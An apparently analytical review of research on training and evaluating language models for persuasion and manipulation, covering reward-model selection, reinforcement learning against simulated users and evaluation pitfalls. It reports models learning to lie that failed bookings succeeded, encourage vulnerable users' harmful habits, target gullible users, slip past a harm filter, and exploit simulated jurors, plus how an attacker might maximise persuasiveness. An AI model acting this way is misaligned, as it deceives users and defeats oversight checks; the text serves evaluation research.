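A model that manipulates a lot on one task may rarely do so on another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one, two models bargained over 100 tokens and could lie about how much the tokens were worth to them. In another, a model answered a buyer's questions about defects in the product it was selling. The others were a debate, a hiring committee, a shared village fund and an email inbox. The researchers varied how far the prompt permitted manipulation, what the model stood to gain, and how much manipulation would help.

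They then ranked the models from most to least manipulative in each of the first five settings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative seller. With only six models, any single correlation is very noisy. The settings also measure different things. The debate score is how far the jurors' beliefs moved, while the village score is how many tokens a model kept for itself, which it could do without influencing anybody. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that one test can replace the others.

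Changing the models' pay-offs had much more effect than restating their goal in the prompt. In the bargaining game, five of the six models rarely lied once the penalty for lying exceeded anything they could gain. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly changed.

Jiang and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this. The open-weight models pushed the company's option in 69.3% of replies, up from 54.1%, when the prompt promised the assistant 100 points for a sale and told it to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared. That advice may have contributed more to the increase than the points did.

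Models also differ in how far a prompt can move them. Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 extra instructions to pursue a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option, and it made more use of emotional blackmail and of tactics that foster dependence. Instructions to respect the user's autonomy reduced both. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to either kind of instruction in ways that affected the user's resistance. (The starting point in these tests may not be pure default behaviour, because each scenario came with an instruction stating the assistant's primary objective.)

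In a fine-tuning experiment, the original model and the trained copy should face the same tasks, prompts and incentives. Researchers should also test both on tasks that were not in the training. A copy trained to win arguments may be no more manipulative than the original when selling a product, and a baseline measured only on arguments would not reveal that.

### What the baselines say about potential

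A model that scores high when instructed to manipulate can be at least that manipulative without any training. In the finance experiments, Gemini 3 Pro flipped 65% of opposing beliefs, compared with 35% for the cards, so anyone able to write a similar prompt could already have had that much influence in a similar setting. Fine-tuning can only show how much more influence is possible.

Low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in no more than 2.1% of replies under any of the prompts that Jiang and colleagues tried, while the older GPT-4.1-mini did so in 66.9% when openly given the goal. The newer model is very likely able to recommend a voucher, so its score almost certainly reflects what it is disposed to do and is very little evidence of what it could do after retraining. Fine-tuning reveals the most about models like this, even though they look the safest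 beforehand.

Gemini's weak results in health may be a milder case. Participants who discussed supplements with it found it repetitive. When it had only the covert goal, they rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the policy conversations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. If so, a version without those safeguards could be considerably more persuasive. An evaluator could check this by testing a helpful-only model before training anything.

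Small experiments can also miss a real change. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than its predecessors, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide to establish a difference. They consider a real increase the most likely explanation. The same problem would affect a comparison between a model and its fine-tuned copy, and it matters most when a company checks the result against a threshold for manipulation.

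Ethics also limits what researchers can measure. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so the most anyone could lose in their experiments was a small bonus. Researchers can only extrapolate from those results to judge whether the same model could talk someone out of their life savings. On the most dangerous topics, they have measured how often models attempt manipulation but not whether it works, and the effects measured on harmless topics may not carry over.

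Fine-tuning makes this limit tighter, because an ethics board that approves conversations with Gemini may not approve conversations with a copy trained to be as manipulative as possible. Evaluators may then have to test the copy on simulated listeners. If so, they need to measure the original model on the same simulated listeners. Comparing the copy's cue rate with simulated listeners to the original's rate with real people could make manipulation appear to double even if training had changed nothing.

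## Training on persuasive conversations and choosing replies with a reward model

A model trained for persuasion is easy to test on simulated listeners, but only tests on people can show whether the training works on them. The largest such experiment with people, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, was reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It measured how far 19 language models could shift opinions on 707 political issues, and whether two kinds of training made the models more persuasive.

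The study's three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 different people, because some joined more than one experiment. All were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Each participant received a policy at random, such as cutting Britain's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then chatted with a model for between two and ten turns. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The model was instructed in its prompt to persuade the person to support the policy without revealing this goal, using one of eight assigned approaches, such as telling stories, presenting evidence or simply being as persuasive as possible. Afterwards, the participant answered the same three questions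 again.

Most of the control group had a conversation about a nonpolitical topic, such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is an average over everyone, adjusted for their initial views, so an effect of 9 percentage points doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. The average also includes people who already supported the policy, whom the model tried to make more supportive.

The models without persuasion training received the same prompts as those with it, so the baseline was instructed behaviour. The open-weight models had also been trained on 100,000 general chats from which the researchers had removed refusals, so in that respect their baseline resembles a helpful-only model.

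### Imitating conversations that worked

The first method was supervised fine-tuning on conversations from the first experiment. To choose them, Hackenburg and colleagues discarded all conversations with models that had moved people less on average than a single 200-word message written by GPT-4o. For the remaining conversations, they then predicted each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion exceeded this prediction by the most.

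This left 10,302 conversations. The researchers used 9,270 of them to fine-tune two open-weight models from Meta, the small Llama-3.1-8B and the very large Llama-3.1-405B, and kept the rest for testing.

The weak point is the choice of demonstrations. A participant may end up far above the prediction because the conversation was persuasive, because they change their mind easily, or because they answered carelessly the first time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conversations differ in true persuasiveness with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 points, and that everything else about the participant adds a standard deviation of 15 points. The combined standard deviation is about 15.3 points. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen conversations would look about 19 points better than average. Only 9/(9 + 225)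 of that, or about 4%, would come from the conversations themselves. The demonstrations would really be about 0.75 points better than average, giving a model little to imitate.

### Choosing among candidate replies

The second method trains a reward model to score the speaking model's replies and leaves the speaking model unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues started with 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off after every turn, so a conversation with seven turns gave seven examples. The reward model learned to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

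The reward model also learned to predict the participant's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks were meant to stop it from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service.

The speaking model wrote 12 candidate replies to each participant message in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates.

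Selection makes good replies more common but does not change the speaking model's weights, so the model could have sent any of the same replies without it. If a model would write a particular reply 1% of the time, that reply has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of appearing among 12 candidates and an 18% chance among 20. A tactic the model never uses will not appear however many candidates it writes. By contrast, the reinforcement learning in the Old Bailey games changed the speaking model's weights.

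### What each method added

Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the persuasive effect by only 0.26 points across the two Llama models, which was not statistically significant. The effect rose from 5.93 to 6.72 points for the small model and from 7.64 to 7.81 for the large one.

The models did learn from the demonstrations, even though they didn't become noticeably more persuasive. The share of their factual claims that were accurate rose by 4.9 percentage points, perhaps because many of the demonstrations came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than either Llama model.

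The reward model raised the effect for the same two models by 2.32 points, from an average of 7.3. Adding supervised fine-tuning brought no significant further gain. An evaluator who had tried only supervised fine-tuning could have wrongly concluded that training adds nothing to prompting, even though the reward model used data from the same experiment.

The table shows the persuasive effect, in percentage points, for every model that the researchers tested with and without the reward model.

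| Speaking model | Candidates | Without reward model | With reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
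| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The study's best-known figure, that training increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%", comes from the first row of the table, where 8.97 divided by 5.93 is 1.51. This is the largest gain in the table, and looks even larger as a percentage because the small model started from the lowest score. The same calculation gives 28% for the larger Llama. For the commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8, or about 6%. The small model's 3-point gain has a margin of error of about one point either way, with roughly 1,650 people in each group.

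The first row also supports the claim that a small model can match a large one, since 8.97 is slightly above the 8.55 that GPT-4o scored in the same experiment. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says this shows that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". That wording is misleading, because the small model that the researchers fine-tuned reached only 6.72. The one that matched GPT-4o had no persuasion training, but a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose its replies.

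This affects who could reproduce the result. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on the largest commercial models. But this system depended on a commercial model for every reply, and OpenAI could cut off a customer's access to it. The system also required tens of thousands of conversations with real people, which a political consultancy could probably afford but a student could not. A small open-weight model might work nearly as well as the selector, and simulated conversations might replace some of the real ones, but the researchers tested neither.

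### Why selection did little for frontier models

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models benefited less because their replies are more consistent. If all 12 candidates are about equally persuasive, choosing the best one makes little difference.

A simple model makes the argument more precise. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasive effects, and let r be the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. If both follow a normal distribution, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average has a true effect that is, on average, r × s × z points above average. The highest of 12 scores is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 is 1.87 above it. The expected gain is therefore

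gain = r × s × 1.63 for k = 12, and r × s × 1.87 for k = 20.

The values of r and s in this example are invented. Suppose the reward model is fairly inaccurate (r = 0.3) and an open model's replies vary a lot (s = 5 points). Choosing the best of 12 replies then gains 0.3 × 5 × 1.63, or about 2.4 points, close to what the researchers observed for the Llama models. If a frontier model's replies vary much less (s = 1.5 points), choosing the best of 20 gains 0.3 × 1.5 × 1.87, or about 0.84 points. The observed average in the experiment with 20 candidates was 0.80 points.

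(The illustration treats a conversation as a single choice. In reality the reward model chose a reply at every turn, so if the gains simply add up, a total of 2.3 points over seven turns is only a third of a point per choice.)

Another explanation fits the numbers equally well. If the frontier model's replies varied as much as the open model's but the reward model could hardly distinguish the good ones, with s = 5 and r = 0.09, the gain would also be 0.84. This kind of experiment measures only the product of r and s. The researchers report the spread of the reward model's scores for each model, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because scores can bunch together either when the replies differ little or when the reward model can't distinguish them. Separating the two would require many people to respond to each candidate reply, so that the true differences between replies could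 be measured directly.

Estimates of a model's potential depend on whether s or r is small. If s is small, better selection can't make a frontier model much more persuasive, although retraining the model might still shift all its replies. If r is small, somebody with a better reward model could gain several points from the same replies. With s = 5, for example, a perfect reward model choosing from 20 replies would gain more than 9 points.

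Generating more candidates helps much less. The multiplier is 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000, so an attacker who generates 50 times as many replies as the researchers did in the third experiment would gain only about 70% more. The gain could be smaller in practice, because a search through so many replies will tend to find ones the reward model overrates.

The increase from 12 candidates to 20 also doesn't explain why the commercial models gained nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third, because the formula predicts an increase of only about 15%. Chance is a likelier explanation, since the second experiment's result was −0.08 with a margin of error of about one point. The third experiment also included different models.

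Hackenburg and colleagues think their result is probably a lower bound on what a reward model can do. All the candidate replies at a given turn came from the same prompt, with the same randomly assigned approach, so the reward model could choose the best storytelling reply, for example, but could not switch from storytelling to evidence. This allowed the researchers to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the prompt.

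A wider choice of replies could increase persuasiveness considerably, because the prompt that asked for evidence was about 2 points more persuasive than the average of all eight. A selector could capture much of this difference just by learning to recognise replies of that type. But anyone could get the same benefit without training by using the evidence prompt throughout. A complete system could therefore be more persuasive than the ones tested, but the reward model would not necessarily add more once somebody had found the best prompt.

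### More claims, and fewer accurate ones

The evidence prompt told models to lead with facts, data and research findings that the participant was unlikely to know. Its effect was 10.60 points, 27% larger than the 8.34 points for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling was no better than the plain instruction, and appealing to the participant's moral values was slightly worse. Giving models or the reward model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average.

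To find out why evidence worked, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Prompts that led to more claims also tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect, and the researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in that effect across all their conditions. But the prompts also differed in many other ways, and with only eight of them, the correlation of 0.77 is very uncertain, with a range from 0.09 to 0.99.

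Information density appears to explain only a small part of the gain from the reward model. On the Llama models, choosing replies with the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rate may be different when a reward model chooses the replies, but it would have to be far higher to explain the whole gain. The reward model was probably also selecting for other qualities, such as how well a reply answered what the person had just said.

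A later experiment provides stronger evidence that the volume of information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, with frontier models given an evidence prompt. The models were 4.6 points more persuasive. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than coached debaters. Because the comparison was randomised, the limits caused the drop, but they restricted reply length and conversation pace as well as the number of facts.

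The extra information was often wrong. In the 2025 study, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share usually fell where persuasion rose:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
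|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Reward model, commercial models (20 candidates) | +0.8 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Evidence prompt instead of the others, GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.5 | −16 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Choosing replies with the reward model reduced accuracy only slightly, and for commercial models the reduction was too small to detect. Accuracy fell much more because of prompting and whatever OpenAI changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. The OpenAI change also increased persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. A developer's ordinary updates can therefore change a model's persuasiveness more than this deliberate attempt to increase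 it did.

These results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and begin to offer weaker material, so the false claims would be a by-product of making more claims. Two further analyses support this. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Llama-3.1-405B was also no more persuasive when the researchers told it that it was free to invent evidence than when they asked it for real evidence.

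The second of these is a weak test, however, because permission to make things up lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups of participants heard almost equally accurate arguments. Misrepresentation was associated with larger shifts in the Old Bailey games, perhaps because the juror was a program, or because making things up helps most when a speaker has run out of real facts.

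Whether any of this is manipulation is debatable, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not count manipulative cues. But nobody can check dozens of claims during a nine-minute chat. If a large share of them are false, the listener's opinion is based on misrepresented facts, even if the model did not intend to deceive.

### The estimate for a maximally persuasive system

Someone who wanted to influence voters would combine the best model, prompt and training rather than assign prompts at random. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that such a system would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation in their study. For people who started out opposed to the policy, the figures are 26.1 and 15.2.

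Instead of building this system, they used a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict how far opinions would move under each combination of model, training, prompt and personal information. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and calculated how much the people in them had actually changed their opinions, relative to the control group.

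The random forest had to predict each conversation's result without having seen it, so a conversation could not qualify just because its participant happened to shift a lot. If the researchers had picked the 500 conversations with the largest shifts, they would have selected the most changeable participants. A similar problem arises in choosing demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.

The 15.9 points are therefore a real average from real conversations, but they are only the best result among the methods tested. An attacker could try others, such as reinforcement learning on the speaking model or a reward model that chooses across prompts, so the figure is a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve. With so few conversations, it also has a sampling error of probably about 1.5 points either way, judging by the spread of opinions elsewhere in the study.

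Persuasion training accounts for little of the estimated maximum. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 with the evidence prompt had an effect of 15.5 points and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had one of 15.4, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model. Someone could have got close to the maximum just by choosing one of these models and telling it to use evidence.

Results for later frontier models are similar. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured an effect of about 14 points with prompting alone, but on only ten issues, which the debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well. For commercial models, the estimated benefit of training for persuasion in these experiments is around a point or less on top of a good prompt. This estimate covers only best-of-k selection, because nobody changed a commercial speaking model's weights to make it more persuasive.

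The most persuasive combinations were also less accurate. Their 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A participant facing these combinations would thus have heard around seven false claims, compared with about one in an ordinary conversation.

### After a month, and outside a paid study

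Much of the immediate effect fades. When the researchers in the first experiment contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, the effect had shrunk from 8.8 points to 3.2 on one set of issues and from 9.0 to 3.8 on another. Between 36% and 42% of the change remained, which is a lot for a conversation of a few minutes.

But a month later, the advantage of conversation over plain text had almost disappeared. People who read a 200-word message from GPT-4o had moved by 6.1 points at first, and 3.0 points remained, about the same as after a conversation. If the benefit of a reward model fades in the same way, a test on the day of the conversation will overstate how much of it remains by election day. The follow-up took place before the researchers built the reward model, so there is no direct evidence on whether its benefit fades.

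The participants also did not represent the UK population. They chose to join a paid study and had to pass a writing test first. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted some of their main results to match the census on age, sex and education, and found much the same pattern. They argue that comparisons between methods should carry over to other people better than the absolute figures do. If they are right, the finding that the reward model beat supervised fine-tuning is more likely to hold for other people than the figure of 9 points for Llama-3.1-8B with the reward model.

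A harder problem is that people in a study have a reason to talk about politics with a chatbot. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, and most stayed much longer, but they had already set aside the time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested persuasion in more natural conditions by randomly assigning 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version argued covertly against the user's view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. It had little effect on political views. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument and everyday use may offer few openings for one.

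The two results are compatible because a system's effect on a population depends on both how persuasive each conversation is and how many such conversations take place. Fine-tuning experiments measure only persuasiveness. The number of conversations could be larger for a system that contacts people itself, as a scammer or a campaign would, than for an assistant that waits for someone to mention economic policy.

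Changes of opinion may also be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but notes that in other fields a treatment's effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always match. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity. Neither experiment shows how much training for persuasion would add to these effects. A reward model trained on people's stated opinions may select replies that increase agreement on a questionnaire without making anyone more likely to act.

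## Reinforcement learning against simulated users

Unlike best-of-k selection, reinforcement learning trains the model itself to persuade. Researchers usually train it in conversations with other language models that simulate users, rather than with people.

Researchers use simulated users partly because reinforcement learning needs many new conversations with the latest version of the model at every training step. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 64 conversations at each of 182 steps, or about 11,600 per run, and trained several versions. AISI and its partners collected more conversations than that from people, but they could collect them all at once. A human version of the 2026 training run would have to recruit 182 groups of people one after another. Many training methods also compare several attempts to persuade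 the same listener from the same starting point, which isn't possible with a real person, who would remember the earlier attempts.

It would also be wrong to let a model practise manipulation on people, and Williams and Carroll give both expense and ethics as reasons for not using real users.

### How the training loop works

Each step consists of conversations with the simulated user, a score for each conversation, and an update to the persuader's weights. The simulated user's weights stay fixed.

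In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same scenario and is updated based on how each attempt's score compares with the group's average. If four attempts score 3, 1, −1 and −1, the average is 0.5, so the replies in the first two become more likely and those in the other two less likely. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from that scenario.

The score can be the user's approval, such as a rating of each reply. It can also be a belief the user states, such as the juror's probability of convicting in the Old Bailey games, or an action the user takes, such as agreeing to a request.

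### Training for approval

Williams and Carroll used a simulated user's approval as the training signal. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with safety training, and had the simulated user rate its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They then trained the model towards the liked replies and away from the disliked ones, and repeated the process with new conversations.

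The experiments covered four settings. In the therapy setting, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as gambling, and the model learned to give it. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but the user could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. When they asked about politics, it learned to agree with them however extreme their views were. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar ones.

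Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging their gambling. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. Notes on each user's background contained clues about whether the person was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

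The model could also learn from hints that weren't about gullibility. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red. In another variation, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

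This makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a test on 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰), and a standard set of test questions may contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and Carroll ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and it scored no worse than the original model. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model this way needs to test it on the kinds of users used in training and report results for each group separately.

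Neither attempted remedy worked reliably. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on the public tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety training made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them, which the filter was worse at catching.

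The researchers rewarded user satisfaction, not manipulation itself. A company might well do the same for commercial reasons, so the study shows how an ordinary product could become manipulative. It doesn't show how often training on user approval would lead to manipulation in practice, because the researchers chose settings where manipulation would increase the reward, and they acknowledge that some, such as the tool that always fails, are unrealistic.

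### Training for a change of opinion

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded language models for changing stated opinions. They based their design on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. In the theory's standard example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Suppose the prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent defendants. The recommendations cover 60% of defendants, and half of those recommended for conviction are guilty. A judge who knows the prosecutor's rule and reasons correctly will therefore follow every recommendation and convict twice as many people as are guilty.

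The persuader, a 3-billion-parameter model called Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, argued for a claim. The listener, a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward was how far the listener moved along this scale. The researchers trained the persuader on about 2,700 examples from collections of human arguments and tested it on 475. They also tested it on two listeners not used in training.

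The table shows the average movement, in scale points, after three rounds of argument. DeepSeek-R1, a leading model when the study began, had no persuasion training.

| Simulated listener | 3B model before training | 3B model after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

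Training made the small model more persuasive with all three simulated listeners, though it remained less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1 with each. The gap varied widely by listener, with the trained model achieving 30% of DeepSeek-R1's effect on the Llama listener and 92% on the Mistral listener. Replacing the Llama listener with Mistral also raised the untrained model's score by 1.13 points, more than six times what training added with the Llama listener. A score from a single simulated listener is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive a model is in absolute terms.

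### Rewarding changes in private belief

A reward that depends only on the end of a conversation does not show which message affected the outcome. Liu and colleagues tried to solve this by measuring the simulated person's belief after every message.

The simulated users have hidden reasons to resist persuasion. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade a senior doctor to abandon a treatment protocol he helped pioneer. Her strongest argument is that the hospital's accreditation is at risk, but he becomes more resistant at any hint of an administrative motive. The persuader has to discover this by talking to him.

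After each reply, the researchers made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood their worries, whether the persuader was being persuasive, and whether they felt more open to the proposal than before. For each question they subtracted the model's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". The average of the three differences is the belief B, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for message t is

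(B after message t − B before message t) / 2.

Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the total change in B, so the persuader can't earn more by prolonging it. For the trained model, B rose on average from −0.96 to 0.67, which gives a sum of about 0.8. The researchers gave this sum half weight, so it contributed about 0.4 points. The final decision mattered far more, with 3 points for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model could also add or subtract up to 2 points for the quality of the persuasion.

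They trained Qwen3-4B, the small model from the Old Bailey games, and tested it on 120 new scenarios. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in each way.

| Persuader | Accepted | Accepted with a condition | No decision | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.0 | 25.0 | 65.8 | 4.2 |
| Trained on final decision | 24.2 | 18.3 | 49.2 | 8.3 |
| Trained on decision and judge's score | 35.8 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
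| Trained on belief changes only | 19.2 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| Trained on all three | 52.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 25.8 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 6.7 |

Belief rewards helped partly because they let the model learn even when every attempt at a scenario ended the same way. Without them, this happened in 21% of groups, and the model could not learn from those conversations. Most of the improvement came from people who would otherwise have remained undecided, and rejections did not fall.

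Giving belief changes full weight made the results worse. The best version trained this way moved B just as far but won full acceptance in only 30% of conversations. Open questions about the person's concerns raised B the most but had no significant link with acceptance, while detailed plans raised acceptance the most and B the least. As training went on, this model won more agreement in its practice scenarios, but its acceptance rate in the new ones fell from 25% to 17.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at the training scores would have chosen the wrong version.

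### Penalising manipulative tactics

An evaluator can estimate how much of a trained model's gain depends on manipulation by training a second copy with a penalty for manipulative tactics and comparing the two. Wei and colleagues ran an experiment that allows such a comparison. They classed 11 of their 42 persuasion strategies as misaligned, including false information, threats and impersonating an authority, and subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each one it used in a game.

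With the penalty, Qwen3-4B's use of these strategies fell by 57%, and its effect on the juror rose by 27% during training, compared with about 76% without the penalty. Much of the original gain may have depended on tactics that the penalty discouraged, or the penalised model may have failed to find honest arguments that would have worked as well. When the researchers first trained the model on clean examples from a stronger model, it used even fewer misaligned strategies and its effect rose slightly more, by 31%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the same examples raised the gain from 26% to 48.5%.

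Other remedies were less effective. Telling the prosecutor which strategies to avoid helped at first, but the effect wore off as training continued. When taught to recognise its own inventions, it learned to spot them with near-perfect accuracy, but this hardly changed how many misaligned strategies it used.

The same language model played the juror and checked the prosecutor's messages for misaligned strategies. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from tactics that this model fails to detect, much as the booking assistant learned to get past its filter.

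### Persuading people or exploiting the simulator

If a simulated listener has a weakness that people lack, training may teach the model to exploit it. In the Old Bailey games, trained prosecutors increasingly wrote sentences like "I urge you to update your belief". That would be strange to say to a juror, but it could well work on a program that has to report a number after every message.

Researchers often answer this worry by testing the trained model on listeners that were not used in training. Cheng and You did so, as did Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found that their model won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of 60 scenarios and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, more than any of the prompted models they compared it with. This makes it unlikely that the model had learned only the quirks of one listener. However, all three listeners in that test had the same instructions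 to accept once the persuader had resolved every concern and to end the conversation if the persuader kept repeating points. A model could do well with all three by learning to satisfy those instructions, which people do not have.

A study of helpfulness shows how misleading these tests can be. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model told to role-play a user, and another with a simulator they had fine-tuned on messages from real users. Then 283 people compared the assistants' replies while working on a piece of writing.

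The assistant trained with the role-player improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when talking with that role-player. With the fine-tuned simulator, which it had not trained with, it scored 72.9, 12 points more than the original assistant's 60.9. But people preferred its replies to the original's only 50.6% of the time, which is not detectably better than chance. The same judge models scored both the training and the simulator tests, so the assistant may have learned to write replies that those models score highly. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time.

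Persuasion may be even harder to simulate than requests for help with writing. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each of 391 people with a language model instructed to imitate that person's background and personality. The models changed their opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. For most of the main models tested, the average final opinion showed no consistent bias in either direction, but the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. This is a serious flaw in a training target, because reinforcement learning depends on knowing which of several replies works best, and a simulator that gets the average right can still reward the wrong replies.

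An effect measured on simulated users can be larger or smaller than the same model's effect on people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, which inflated the success of the systems they tested. But *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that language models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A model trained on such listeners might never learn the emotional tactics that would work best on people.

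### Making simulated listeners more like people

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built listeners that follow mathematical descriptions of how people reason. One of these, Grether's model, changes how much weight a listener gives to prior belief and to new evidence:

odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

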